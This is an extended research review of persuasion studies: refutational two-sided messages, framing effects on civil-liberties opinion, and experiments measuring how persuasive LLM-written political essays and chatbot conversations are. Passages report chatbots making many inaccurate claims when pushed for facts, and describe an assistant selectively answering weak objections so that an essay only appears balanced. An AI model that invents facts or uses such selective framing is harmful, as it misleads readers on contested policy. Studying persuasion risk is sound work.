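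Restating the opponent's case accurately raised trust by 0.04 points on a seven-point scale compared with not mentioning the opponent, which is no detectable gain. Distorting the opponent's case lowered trust by 0.35 points and reasonableness by 0.67. Persuasiveness did not differ significantly between the three versions. If two-sided messages persuaded mainly through credibility, speakers who distorted the opponent's case should also have been less persuasive. The study can't rule out a small effect on persuasion, because the estimates are imprecise and different people rated trust and persuasion.

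These participants had also just read what the first speaker said, so they could see the distortion. Someone reading a newspaper essay usually can't, so an essay that caricatures the critics of police cameras might lose less trust than the distorted replies did.

Another explanation is that a refutation removes objections that readers already have. Someone who thinks of the privacy problem halfway through a one-sided essay has a reason to resist the rest of it, and an essay that answers the problem removes that reason. Raising an objection without answering it makes an essay less persuasive because it gives readers a doubt and no help in resolving it. In marketing research, Cornelis found that two-sided messages do harm when they leave people strongly ambivalent, and that refutation overcomes this harm.

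If refutation worked only by answering objections readers already had, it should help most with opponents, who have the most objections, and with educated people, who can probably think of more. Hovland and his colleagues found roughly this, but the meta-analyses did not. Perhaps supporters have more doubts than researchers assume. Almost anyone, including people who want cameras at a protest, can think of something wrong with them.

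A refutation may also persuade simply because it adds more argument. To answer the objection about lawful protesters, the writer has to add facts about deleted images or police supervision, which are themselves reasons to support the cameras. More evidence makes messages more persuasive, and that gain would not depend much on who was reading. Xu and colleagues found that readers rated the arguments of the refutational correction as more convincing, which fits this explanation. This is weak support, because people who believe a statement tend to call the arguments for it convincing, whatever changed their minds.

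The evidence fits the last two explanations better than the credibility explanation. An essay therefore becomes more persuasive mostly by answering the objection, and politely acknowledging critics will add little.

### Readers with moral convictions

Many people who oppose police cameras at protests see the issue as a matter of right and wrong, and they may react differently from people weighing costs and benefits. Xu and Petty (2021), in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for Morally Based Attitudes*, found that when readers' views had a strong moral basis, two-sided messages against those views made them more open to the opposing position than one-sided messages did. Xu and Petty (2022), in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes*, found the same in three studies with 963 people whose attitudes were strong for other reasons.

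As Liekefett and Becker point out, these experiments found that people said they were more open to opposing views, but did not find that their attitudes changed. Some of the questions could also have measured a general liking for the message. A committed civil libertarian might finish a two-sided essay with more respect for its author but the same opinion of the cameras.

These studies suggest that readers with moral convictions are less likely to dismiss a text if it acknowledges their view. They give no reason to expect a larger change in these readers' support from a single essay. This could still matter over time, because a person who is willing to hear one argument may be willing to hear the next.

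### Three versions of the camera essay

Here is a one-sided version of the essay, cut down to a paragraph.

> London's police made 962 arrests in a year with the help of live facial recognition, some for rape and knife crime. A protest brings thousands of people into one place, and no officer can remember every face on a watchlist. Parliament should allow the cameras because they can find the wanted person while everyone else marches.

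The refutational version adds an objection and an answer before the last sentence.

> Peaceful marchers have little reason to stay at home, although critics fear that cameras will scare people away from lawful protests. The system immediately deletes any image that matches nobody on the list, and an officer decides what to do about any possible match.

The non-refutational version adds only the objection.

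> Critics fear that cameras will scare people away from lawful protests, including people whom the police do not suspect of anything.

Suppose average support for the cameras is 50 out of 100 among people who have read nothing, and the one-sided version raises it to 54. This 4-point increase is close to the effect of the GPT-3 message about smoking. With O'Keefe's averages and a standard deviation of 27 points, the refutational version would raise support to about 58 and the non-refutational version to about 51.

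The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers. An extra 4 points would double the essay's effect, which seems a lot for two or three sentences, and results for individual messages vary widely. The averages also come mostly from subjects other than civil liberties. Even the version with the unanswered objection still raises support slightly, so mentioning a problem with the cameras weakens the case for them but doesn't make the essay neutral.

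Under the old rule from the army experiment, people who already support cameras would respond best to the one-sided version. Based on the meta-analyses, the versions should rank in the same order of effectiveness for supporters and opponents. If an opponent's letter appears a week later, the refutational version should keep more of its effect than the one-sided version, though only a single old experiment supports this.

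How well the refutation works also depends on how good the answer is. The answer above is accurate but incomplete. It leaves out that the software can wrongly match an innocent person to someone on the list, and that a protester who doesn't trust the police may stay at home whatever happens to the images. Under the elaboration likelihood model, a careful reader might notice these omissions and be less convinced than if the essay hadn't raised the subject, while a quick reader may notice only that the critics got an answer.

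### What "address the other side" does to an essay

A user might give this instruction to make the essay fairer. If the assistant is still trying to persuade, it will probably answer the objections it raises, because students learn to write persuasive essays that way and its training data contains many such essays. The likely result is a refutational essay, which is on average more persuasive than the one-sided essay it replaces.

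O'Keefe regards the advantage of refutation as good news. People who study argument think advocates have a duty to respond to objections, and it would be discouraging if honest debaters lost because they did so. Readers benefit too, since someone who sees only the one-sided version might never learn that anyone worries about lawful protesters. But if the concern is that AI-written essays will build support for rights-restricting policies, instructing the AI to answer objections makes the problem slightly worse, while also making the essay look more balanced.

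The assistant also chooses which objections to answer. It could answer the complaint that cameras are expensive and skip the problem of false matches, and the essay would still appear to have addressed the objections. Younis's results suggest that even an essay that distorts the opposing case may persuade as well as one that presents it accurately.

Instructing the AI to include the best objection and leave it unanswered would instead make the essay less persuasive, though the expected reduction is only about 3 points. Few people who want to win an argument will ask for that. The essay would also seem odd, because readers expect a writer who raises an objection to address it.

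In their audit of Facebook posts, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues counted a post as accepted even if the model had added counterarguments. Such posts may have been more persuasive than purely one-sided ones if the model also answered the counterarguments in the post.

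## Experiments on changing opinions about civil liberties

Most experiments on two-sided messages were about products, health or foreign affairs. Experiments suggest that opinions about civil liberties change about as easily as other policy opinions, even though people grow up hearing that free speech and fair trials are good things. It is less clear whether arguments for restricting a liberty work better than arguments for protecting it. In Russia, tolerant people were easier to persuade than intolerant ones, but surveys in the United States found the same on some questions and the opposite on others.

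### Free speech in principle and in practice

In 1960 the political scientists James Prothro and Charles Grigg published a survey of registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 95% and 98% agreed with general statements about democracy, for example that the minority should be free to try to win majority support for its opinions. But only 63% would let someone speak publicly against churches and religion in their city, and only 44% would let a Communist do so in favour of Communism.

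Herbert McClosky found a similar gap in a national survey published in 1964. About 89% of Americans said they believed in free speech for all, whatever their views, but half agreed that a book with wrong political views does not deserve to be published. Among about 3,000 party activists, 18% agreed. Perhaps people who often argue about politics have had more practice applying the principle to speech they hate.

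People in these surveys may recite the principle without having thought about what it requires, or a particular case may bring in something else they care about, such as religion or safety, that the general statement leaves out. A survey taken after the attacks of September 2001 fits the second explanation better. *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) analysed telephone interviews with nearly 1,500 Americans, and Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) lists the answers. On the general question, 55% were unwilling to give the government broader powers to fight terrorism if that meant limiting constitutional protections. Several specific protections had far more support, with 92% opposing government investigation of non-violent protesters, 82% opposing racial profiling and 77% opposing searches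 of suspected terrorists without a warrant. Others had less support, and 60% said schoolteachers should have no right to criticise anti-terrorism policies in class.

Here the general question mentioned a trade-off, and support for liberty was much lower than in 1960. So the wording of the question may matter more than whether it is abstract or concrete. KFF, an American health-policy organisation that helped run another survey in late 2001, likewise reported that the vast majority of Americans strongly believed in civil liberties in principle but would give up some of them to fight terrorism.

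This helps someone who wants an essay in favour of police cameras at protests. The essay only has to bring up safety and doesn't have to attack the right to protest, which nearly every reader supports. An essay against the cameras has to take the extra, though not necessarily difficult, step of persuading readers that this right is at stake.

### Two news reports about a Klan rally

The best-known experiment on this subject tested news reports instead of essays. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (1997), Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed 222 university students one of two local television stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, an American white-supremacist organisation. One story presented the rally as a free-speech issue, and the other as a disruption of public order. Students who saw the free-speech story were more willing to let the Klan speak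 and march, by more than half a point on a seven-point scale, or roughly 10 points out of 100. A second experiment found the same pattern using a simulated electronic news service.

Nelson and colleagues also tested how the stories influenced the students. The stories changed how important the students thought public order was, but the researchers found no sign that either story made its theme come to mind more readily. The students all knew beforehand that the Klan has a right to speak and that its rallies can turn violent, and the stories affected how they weighed the two.

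There was no group that saw neither story, so the 10 points could be the work of one story or of both.

Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found a far larger gap in 2004 by changing a few words in a survey question about letting a hate group hold a rally. 85% of people were in favour when the question mentioned the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it mentioned the possibility of violence. These figures are shares of people, who answered seconds after reading the words, so an essay read in everyday life should not be expected to shift opinion by 40 points.

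James Druckman repeated the Klan experiment in 2001 with articles that appeared to come from either *The New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. The choice of frame changed opinions when the article carried the *Times*'s name but had no detectable effect when it carried the *Enquirer*'s. The camera essay may therefore be more persuasive as a letter in a respected local paper than as an anonymous post with the same words.

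### Talking people out of their answers

News stories reach supporters and opponents alike, so to find out whose mind is easier to change, a researcher has to argue with each person separately. Sniderman and three colleagues did this in *The Clash of Rights* (1996), which drew on interviews with about 2,000 Canadians and a separate sample of politicians, lawyers and officials. The interviewer asked for an opinion, argued against it, and asked whether the person still held it. The researchers argued that disputes over rights mostly come from real conflicts between values, and that educated elites have these conflicts too.

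The political scientist James Gibson used the technique in Russia and published the results in 1998. He treated a person's first answer as an "opening bid" rather than a settled attitude. The interviewer asked each Russian to imagine that the authorities had kept a political group they disliked off the ballot in a parliamentary election, and asked whether they supported that decision. The interviewer then presented three arguments for the other side and, after each one, gave the person a chance to change position.

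The figures come from Wikisum's *Gibson*, an archived set of notes by graduate students, so they are approximate. About 67% of the Russians supported the ban at first, and the arguments for tolerance reduced that to about 50%. About 23% opposed the ban, and the arguments for intolerance reduced that to about 13%. Tolerant people were easier to persuade, since their group lost 10 of its 23 points, or 43%, while the intolerant group lost 17 of its 67, or 25%.

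In *Negative Liberty*, his book about the American surveys, Davis reports the same kind of test on three policies against terrorism. Each time, the interviewers gave only one argument, which they asked people to suppose was true. For example, they asked opponents of the indefinite detention of suspected noncitizens to suppose that it would prevent crimes, and supporters to suppose that innocent people could be locked up for a very long time without charge.

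| Restriction | Supported it at first | Supporters who moved towards liberty | Opponents who moved towards the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a disliked group off the ballot (Russia) | 67% | 25% | 43% |
| Making it a crime to belong to a terrorist organisation (US) | 71% | 15% | 55% |
| Detaining suspected noncitizens indefinitely (US) | 47% | 42% | 43% |
| Stopping people because of race or ethnicity (US) | 16% | 39% | 14% |

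The rows are not strictly comparable, because the Russian figures count people who gave up their position, while the American ones appear to include people who only softened it. The 39% are counted here as people who became less supportive of racial profiling. The summary table in Davis's book lists them as becoming more supportive, but the book's breakdowns by ideology, race and fear of terrorism all point to the reading used here.

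Only the results for the first two restrictions support the idea that it is easier to persuade people to give up a liberty than to protect it. On detention, the two sides were equally likely to change their opinions. On racial profiling, supporters of the restriction changed theirs nearly three times as often as opponents. In all three cases where one side changed more often, that side held the less popular view.

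One reason to expect this is that people who answer surveys carelessly make up a larger share of a small group than of a large one. If 10 of every 100 Russians had answered at random, half each way, they would have given 5 of the 23 tolerant answers and 5 of the 67 intolerant ones. Such people will often give a different answer when asked again, whatever argument they hear. This could explain part of Gibson's asymmetry, though probably not all of it. People with an unpopular view may also have heard fewer arguments for it, or may feel more awkward defending it to a stranger on the telephone.

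The arguments also differed in strength. People who wanted to protect members of suspect organisations had to suppose that these members "are actually supporting terrorist activities", which undermines most of the case for protecting them. People who favoured the restriction had to suppose only that members were being judged guilty by association, which is close to what they had just endorsed. That may be why 37% of those in favour became even firmer after hearing an argument meant to change their minds. Such movement in the opposite direction to the one intended was common. On detention, 23% of the opponents and 17% of the supporters hardened their view.

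Neither the Russian nor the American study included a group that answered the question again without hearing an argument, so the studies can't show how many people would have changed their answer anyway. The interviewers also waited for each person's opinion and then presented the argument against it, which an essay can't do. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the size of an essay's effect, though they are more useful for identifying which readers are easiest to persuade.

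In Russia, people who saw the world in black and white were easier to persuade. The American survey found something similar on racial profiling, where 20% of the most dogmatic opponents moved towards the restriction, compared with 10% of the least dogmatic. This is surprising because dogmatic people are supposed to be stubborn. According to the student notes on Gibson, dogmatic people have few considerations in mind, so three new ones make a big difference.

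### Threat and trust

Arguments for restricting a civil liberty usually start by describing a danger. Davis and Silver found that the more threatened Americans felt after September 2001, the less they supported civil liberties. Trust in government also mattered. In the statistical model in Davis's book, people who were unconcerned about another attack and never trusted the federal government took the pro-liberty side on about 67% to 72% of the questions, compared with 46% to 50% for people who were concerned and always trusted it. Fear made hardly any difference among people with little trust in the government.

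These are correlations from a survey, and frightened people may have differed from calm ones in other ways. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gives stronger evidence. It surveyed 13,337 people in seven countries in March and April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. A random half first saw material about what would happen if the virus spread unchecked, including photographs of overwhelmed hospitals and an explanation of exponential growth. The material also explained how social distancing could slow the spread, but it did not mention civil liberties.

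The result that Alsan and colleagues emphasise is that increased worry about health raised people's willingness to sacrifice their own rights by 16 percentage points. That is the estimated effect of one standard deviation of extra worry, which is a lot. The material itself raised worry by only 0.128 standard deviations. Its own effect on opinion was therefore much smaller:

0.128 × 16 points ≈ 2 points

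The same calculation gives about 2.6 points for relaxing privacy protections, 2.7 for giving up a free press and 2.8 for agreeing to receive a link to a contact-tracing app, which records whom a person has been near. There was no detectable effect on support for restricting movement. The 2-point estimate is a share of people and is only just distinguishable from zero.

The smaller figures are the right ones to compare with an essay's effect, because they measure how the material affected people who saw it. They also depend on fewer assumptions. To get from 2 points to 16, the researchers had to assume that the material changed opinions only by making people more worried about health, but it could also have persuaded them in other ways, such as by explaining why keeping people apart works.

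The larger figure is still useful for thinking about real emergencies, which frighten people far more than a web page can. In a separate survey that ran for most of a year in 13 countries, Alsan and colleagues used weekly changes in local COVID-19 deaths to estimate the effect of worry. One standard deviation of extra worry raised willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by 10.5 percentage points and willingness to suspend democratic procedures by 22.9 points. Many people who read an essay for emergency powers in the week of an attack or an outbreak will already half agree with it, but most of the shift in opinion that week will be due to the event rather than the essay.

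Information about the dangers of restrictions also changes opinions. In *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues studied 8,206 people in five Western democracies. A randomly chosen group read about how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. They became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them in the long term, but their general support for democratic procedures did not rise. An essay against police cameras could similarly describe a case in which the software picked out an innocent person.

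Some threatening information is about a group rather than an event. Merola, reviewing earlier work by George Marcus and colleagues, notes that encountering certain information about a disliked group just once can significantly reduce people's willingness to tolerate that group. This suggests that, in the camera essay, one paragraph about a violent faction among the marchers might affect readers' opinions more than several about the software's accuracy.

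### Both sides at once, or one after the other

In most of these experiments people heard one side, but a 2010 study by Dennis Chong and James Druckman varied this. About 1,300 Americans read arguments about the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers after the September 2001 attacks. The argument in favour was about preventing terrorism, and the argument against was about civil liberties. Some people read one argument, some read both together, and some read one first and the other in a later session. A second experiment did the same for a dispute about urban growth.

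When people read the arguments for and against the law at the same time, the effects cancelled out and opinion ended up about where it would have been with no argument. When days or weeks separated the arguments, most people's opinions followed the more recent one, because the effect of the first had largely worn off by the time they read the second.

The exception was a group that the researchers asked to judge, as they read, how each statement affected their support for the law. They formed an opinion during the first session and tended to keep it, and the later argument had much less effect on them. In terms of the elaboration likelihood model, this task made them behave like careful readers.

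Sniderman and Theriault also asked a version of their question about the hate group's rally that raised both free speech and violence. People who heard this version tended to fall back on their own values, so those who cared most about order opposed the rally and those who cared most about freedom supported it. Hearing both sides mainly kept the wording from determining people's answers, and it didn't make everyone a moderate.

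Chong and Druckman's opposing arguments, which they had chosen with the help of earlier tests, were about equally strong. A non-refutational two-sided essay, by contrast, gives the case for the cameras at length and mentions an objection in passing. One weak sentence about privacy at the end of an 800-word essay can't be expected to cancel the effect of the rest, but a full opposing essay on the same page might.

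In practice the two sides seldom appear together. If the reply to a letter supporting the cameras runs a week later, most readers who see both will probably lean towards the reply. But those who miss the reply will be influenced only by the first letter. In the study of newspaper opinion pieces, the effect lasted at least a month. This is longer than Chong and Druckman's results would suggest, possibly because a whole opinion piece gives people more to remember than a short argument in a survey does.

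### Is the case for restriction easier to win?

Essays for restricting civil liberties might be more persuasive than equally good essays for protecting them, because fear is a strong motive and tolerating people one despises takes effort. If they were, an assistant that wrote equally good essays for both sides would still push opinion towards restriction.

Gibson's figures are the best support for this idea, and the American answers about terrorist organisations are consistent with it. The evidence on threat supports it slightly, since danger is easier to find in the case for a restriction than in the case against one. But the American answers about racial profiling are evidence against it, and those about detention show no difference. Material for and against pandemic restrictions persuaded people. The Klan experiment can't test the idea because it had no group that saw neither story, and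 the Patriot Act experiment can't because Chong and Druckman chose arguments of similar strength.

The number of minds an essay changes depends on how many readers disagree with it, as well as on how easily they are persuaded. Essays for restrictions may therefore not change more minds overall, even if people who favour liberty are easier to persuade. Suppose that 60 of 100 readers support police cameras at protests, 40 oppose them, and Gibson's rates apply. An essay for the cameras would persuade 43% of the 40 opponents, or about 17 people, and an essay against them would persuade 25% of the 60 supporters, or 15 people. If 70 readers supported the cameras, the essay against them would persuade more people, about 18 compared with 13. The two essays would persuade equal numbers if support were about 63%.

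Real essays would convert far fewer people than three arguments from an interviewer do, but the break-even point depends only on the ratio between the conversion rates in each direction. In Russia, where 67% favoured the ban, arguments for tolerance changed more minds in total than arguments for intolerance. So any advantage for restriction should be largest where the restriction is still unpopular, since an essay against it has more people to persuade where most already support it.

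The present evidence gives no good reason to assume that either side of the camera debate has a general advantage. A proper test would randomly assign people to read an essay for a restriction, an equally strong essay against it, or an irrelevant text, and would repeat this for several restrictions with different levels of support. Each study described here lacks at least one of these features.

### Other countries and other years

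The studies cover Canadians in the 1980s, Russians in the 1990s and Americans after a terrorist attack, and the newest experiments date from the pandemic. Opinions on civil liberties differ widely between countries. At the start of the pandemic, 83% of people in China and 42% in Japan said they were willing to sacrifice civil liberties, according to Alsan and colleagues. A message could have quite different effects in two countries simply because one has more people left to persuade.

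Opinions also change within a country. According to Newser's *One in Four Would Trade Rights for Security*, 47% of Americans were willing to trade basic civil liberties for security in January 2002, but only about 25% were in a poll after Osama bin Laden's death. Reduced fear, the obvious explanation, may not account for the drop. Davis interviewed some of the same Americans again in the years after 2001 and found that falling trust in the government predicted changes in their support for civil liberties, while changes in how threatened they felt did not.

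The tolerance experiments also differ from the camera essay in that they asked about other people's rights. Most viewers lose nothing themselves if the Klan is barred from marching, whereas a camera scans everyone who walks past it, including the reader. This difference may matter less than it seems, because in the pandemic experiment, 72% of people who had not seen the material were willing to sacrifice their own rights and 71% were willing to sacrifice other people's.

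People who had little trust in their local police were among the least willing to trade away liberties in the 2001 survey, and the police would be running the cameras. Black Americans were also more protective of civil liberties than white or Latino Americans in that survey, and in the pandemic surveys people with less income or education were less willing to give up rights in every country. An essay that dwells on terrorism will probably persuade readers like these least, and they may be more interested in who checks what the police do with the images.

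## Experiments with AI-written political messages

In experiments where people read a fixed AI-written argument of about 200 words for a policy, their support for it rose on average by roughly 2 to 7 points on a 100-point scale. One of these experiments included police use of live facial recognition among its topics. Most of the larger figures in this field come from studies that used conversations with chatbots, or that counted the people who changed sides instead of measuring how far opinions moved.

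### Messages by GPT-3

*How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, published by Josh Goldstein and colleagues in 2024, reports one of the early tests. The researchers had GPT-3 write articles making the same claims as articles from covert Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns. About 24% of Americans who had read no article agreed with the claims, compared with 47% of those who had read the original propaganda and 44% of those who had read GPT-3's version. The claims were about foreign affairs, on which presumably few readers had firm opinions, so the 20-point rise is a poor guide to how far an essay would shift opinion on a policy that people already argue about. The result is notable mainly because GPT-3, a weak model by later standards, was nearly as persuasive as professional propagandists.

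Bai and colleagues chose policies that Americans were more likely to have opinions about. Their three experiments had a total of 4,829 participants, and the first two also tested messages written by ordinary people. In the smoking experiment, these writers already supported the ban and competed for a $100 prize for the most persuasive message. The table gives the rise in support compared with people who read an irrelevant text.

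| Policy | AI text | Text by ordinary people | AI text that a person picked from five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban in public places | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| One of four other policies | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

The four other policies were a carbon tax, a larger child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration. The differences between the AI's texts and those by ordinary people were small enough to be due to chance. In the weapons experiment, about 94% of those who read an AI text thought a human had written it.

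AI texts picked by a person did slightly better than other AI texts, by 0.94 points on average, though this too could be chance. Someone who asks for five drafts of the camera essay and sends the one they like best to the newspaper might gain a little, but people are not very good at predicting which message will persuade others.

The assault weapons ban comes closest of these policies to restricting a civil liberty, since many Americans regard owning such weapons as a constitutional right. The AI-written messages about it also had the smallest effect. This doesn't show that restrictions on rights are harder to argue for, because opinions on guns are unusually polarised in the United States and the ordinary writers were not much more persuasive.

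The AI texts worked better on readers who already leaned towards the policy. In the first two experiments, a reader whose support started at 80 out of 100 gained about 3 points more than one who started at 20. Strong Democrats gained about 5 points more than strong Republicans. Bai and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and later experiments with conversations found larger changes among opponents. Still, part of the average rise in support after a camera essay may come from readers who already supported the cameras.

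### Newer models

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants a 200-word message instead of a conversation. GPT-4o's message raised support by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9, about twice as much as the texts in Bai's experiments. Conversations moved opinion a further 2.94 points with GPT-4o and a further 3.60 points with GPT-4.5, which was 52% more than GPT-4.5's message.

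The effect of GPT-4o's text alone is about 6 or 7 points. The 6.1 figure is slightly lower than the 7 implied by the researchers' figure of 41%, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, but the difference is too small to matter here.

All the texts had about 200 words, so length can't explain why this is twice what Bai and colleagues found. Better models are a likely reason. GPT-3 was only as persuasive as ordinary people, whereas later models have clearly been more persuasive, at least in conversation. Bai and colleagues doubt that a better model makes much difference to a short text. They gave GPT-4 the same instruction about the smoking ban and found its language very similar to GPT-3's. However, two messages can use similar language and still differ in how good their arguments are.

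The choice of policies probably also matters. For GPT-4o's message, Hackenburg and colleagues picked ten policies with moderate public support, which left room for opinions to change. GPT-4.5's message covered hundreds of policies, many of which most people rarely think about. The participants were British, and before reading anything they had to write down why they held their opinion. This may have made them read more attentively, but it could also have made them more attached to their view.

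Both figures may be too high for people who come across an essay in a newspaper. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited all their participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Velez and colleagues tested openly persuasive AI conversations about basic income on Prolific users and on registered voters recruited by email. The conversations moved the Prolific users by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another, but the registered voters by only 0.36. The two tests were not identical, but the difference suggests that regular survey-takers may be easier to persuade than other people. Bai and colleagues also used Prolific for the smoking experiment, so recruitment doesn't explain the gap between their results and those of Hackenburg and colleagues.

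### Police facial recognition among the subjects

At least two of the ten policies in the GPT-4o test would restrict rights. One was that Britain "should allow police to use live facial recognition technology in public spaces", and another was to take British citizenship away from minors who leave the country to join terrorist organisations.

The published effect of 6.1 points is an average over all ten policies. Each participant was randomly assigned one policy. A persuasive message was read by 1,503 people, while 1,125 read about something non-political, such as pets or phones. If the policies were evenly divided, about 150 people read GPT-4o's case for facial recognition and about 110 were in its control group. Hackenburg and colleagues have posted their data and analysis code online, so other researchers should be able to calculate a separate result for facial recognition.

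That result would be imprecise. If individual opinions varied by about 16 points after adjusting for people's initial opinions, groups of this size would give a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The result could show whether an AI-written case for facial recognition persuades people at all, but it could hardly show whether that case is more or less persuasive than one for building houses on scrubland, another topic on the list.

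The later experiments covered 697 more policy positions. To produce many of them, the researchers chose 15 broad subjects, such as healthcare and civil rights, and GPT-4o divided each subject into six topics and wrote two liberal and two conservative positions on each topic. The civil rights topics included protest and public order, online safety and free speech, and privacy and surveillance. Results for any single position are almost worthless because the control groups had only 2,467 people in total, or three or four per position. Averages over a whole subject are more reliable, and in the public data, conversations about civil rights changed people's views roughly as much as conversations about other subjects. However, the civil rights category also includes equality and discrimination law, where many of the positions would not restrict anyone's speech or privacy.

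These results are no evidence that AI-written arguments fail to persuade when the subject is a civil liberty. GPT-4o's message about facial recognition is the closest match to the camera essay, but it was a quarter as long and was about public spaces in general. None of the experiments described here compared an 800-word essay for a restriction with an equally long essay against it.

### Does conversation help, or just more words?

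A conversation contains much more text than a 200-word message, so some of its advantage may come from the extra arguments, which an essay could also include. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that chatbots typically wrote 614 words per conversation in one experiment and 757 in the next, which is close to the length of the camera essay. However, an essay can't answer a reader's questions, which may limit its effect compared with a conversation.

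*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled persuaders, including 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters helped choose the subjects and were paid to research them. In another experiment, the AI was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for a charity.

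The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The unrestricted AI moved opinion 4.2 points further than the restricted one. Both versions held conversations, so this gap came from the length and speed of the replies. That gap is slightly larger than the advantage of a conversation over a 200-word message.

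These experiments all used dialogue, so they are only indirect evidence about essays. The results suggest that an 800-word essay could be more persuasive than a 200-word one, provided that people read it.

Another experiment supports the idea that a fixed message can persuade people as well as a conversation can. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to persuade Americans that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Some participants talked to a chatbot, which typically wrote about 258 words, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher talking about former students. The chatbot raised support by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.349, both about 9 points out of 100. The researchers had picked a video that worked unusually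 well in an earlier study.

Argyle and colleagues also found that interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word text, and their result is more reliable because they had far more participants. Neither experiment shows how a conversation compares with a text of the same length.

### Facts and false facts

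To find out what makes a chatbot persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues gave it one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the user's moral values or provide plenty of facts and evidence. The instruction to provide facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to appeal to moral values did worse than the plain one. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

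Overall, the researchers' automated fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. About 30% of the claims from the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction were wrong.

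The false claims do not seem to have made the model more persuasive. In one test, the researchers told a model to invent facts whenever this would help. It made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction about facts. Conversations with more false claims also did not persuade people more once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that makes a great many factual claims probably includes more false ones because it runs out of accurate ones.

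An accurate camera essay should therefore persuade readers about as well as one that makes the same number of claims but invents some of them, so an assistant should be able to stay honest without writing a less persuasive essay. Fact-checking such an essay may also do little to reduce its influence. For example, the figure of 962 arrests is correct, but an essay can use it to imply much more than it proves.

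The advantage of facts may not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same instruction about facts and found no benefit on average. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 more persuasive but made GPT-5 much less persuasive, reducing the share of people it won over from about 20% to 11%. They tested newer models than Hackenburg and colleagues did, but on only two policies rather than 707. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that additional evidence makes texts more persuasive, which favours including facts, though their finding comes mostly from texts by people. The size of the benefit for an essay by a particular assistant is uncertain.

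Chen, Kalla and Le also had a language model rate the chatbots' tactics in 4,790 conversations. Opinions changed more when the chatbot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative. They changed less when it admitted uncertainty or acknowledged trade-offs, by about 3 points out of 100 for each step on a five-step rating. Similarly, texts are less persuasive when they leave an objection unanswered. But the researchers did not randomly assign these tactics, and a chatbot may hedge more when the other person already resists.

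### For a policy or against it

The same study found a large difference between the effects of arguing for a policy and arguing against it. In November 2025 the researchers asked 6,157 Americans about either a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour or the tuition policy. The chatbots then argued against each participant's view. The table shows the change in the percentage of people on the chatbot's side, compared with people who had no such conversation.

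| Model | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

These figures are shares of people, not points on a scale.

As Chen and colleagues point out, the two columns describe different people. The chatbots argued for the policies with people who opposed them, and against the policies with people who supported them. Opponents may have been easier to persuade than supporters, or it may be easier to argue for something than against it. If the second explanation is right, the case for police cameras would have an advantage over the case against them.

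Democrats also tend to favour both policies, so the results can't show whether the advantage came from arguing in favour of a policy or from arguing for the liberal side. The camera essay argues in favour of a policy, but Hackenburg and colleagues classed police facial recognition as leaning Conservative, so the two explanations lead to opposite predictions about the essay's effect.

Velez and colleagues found the reverse pattern with basic income. Their openly persuasive conversation moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22, so arguing against the policy worked better. Together, the two studies give no good reason to expect either side of the camera debate to have an advantage.

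The comparison between models is more reliable, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to models. Claude was the most persuasive overall and Grok the least. In an earlier part of the study, with 12,988 participants, conversations with four slightly older models raised support for the tuition policy by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video made by the policy's advocates. In the 2025 study by many of the same researchers, chatbots had only matched campaign advertisements. Newer models are therefore better at persuading people in conversation, and their essays may be more persuasive too. Companies have released stronger models since, so all these figures are somewhat out of date.

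### What remains after a month

Part of the effect fades within weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36% of the original effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. Two other teams found that somewhat more of the effect persisted.

| Message | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
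|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o conversations on many policies | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Chatbot conversation on tuition | Five weeks | 57% |
| Three-minute video on tuition | Five weeks | 56% |
| Chatbot conversation on social media | Three weeks | 60% |

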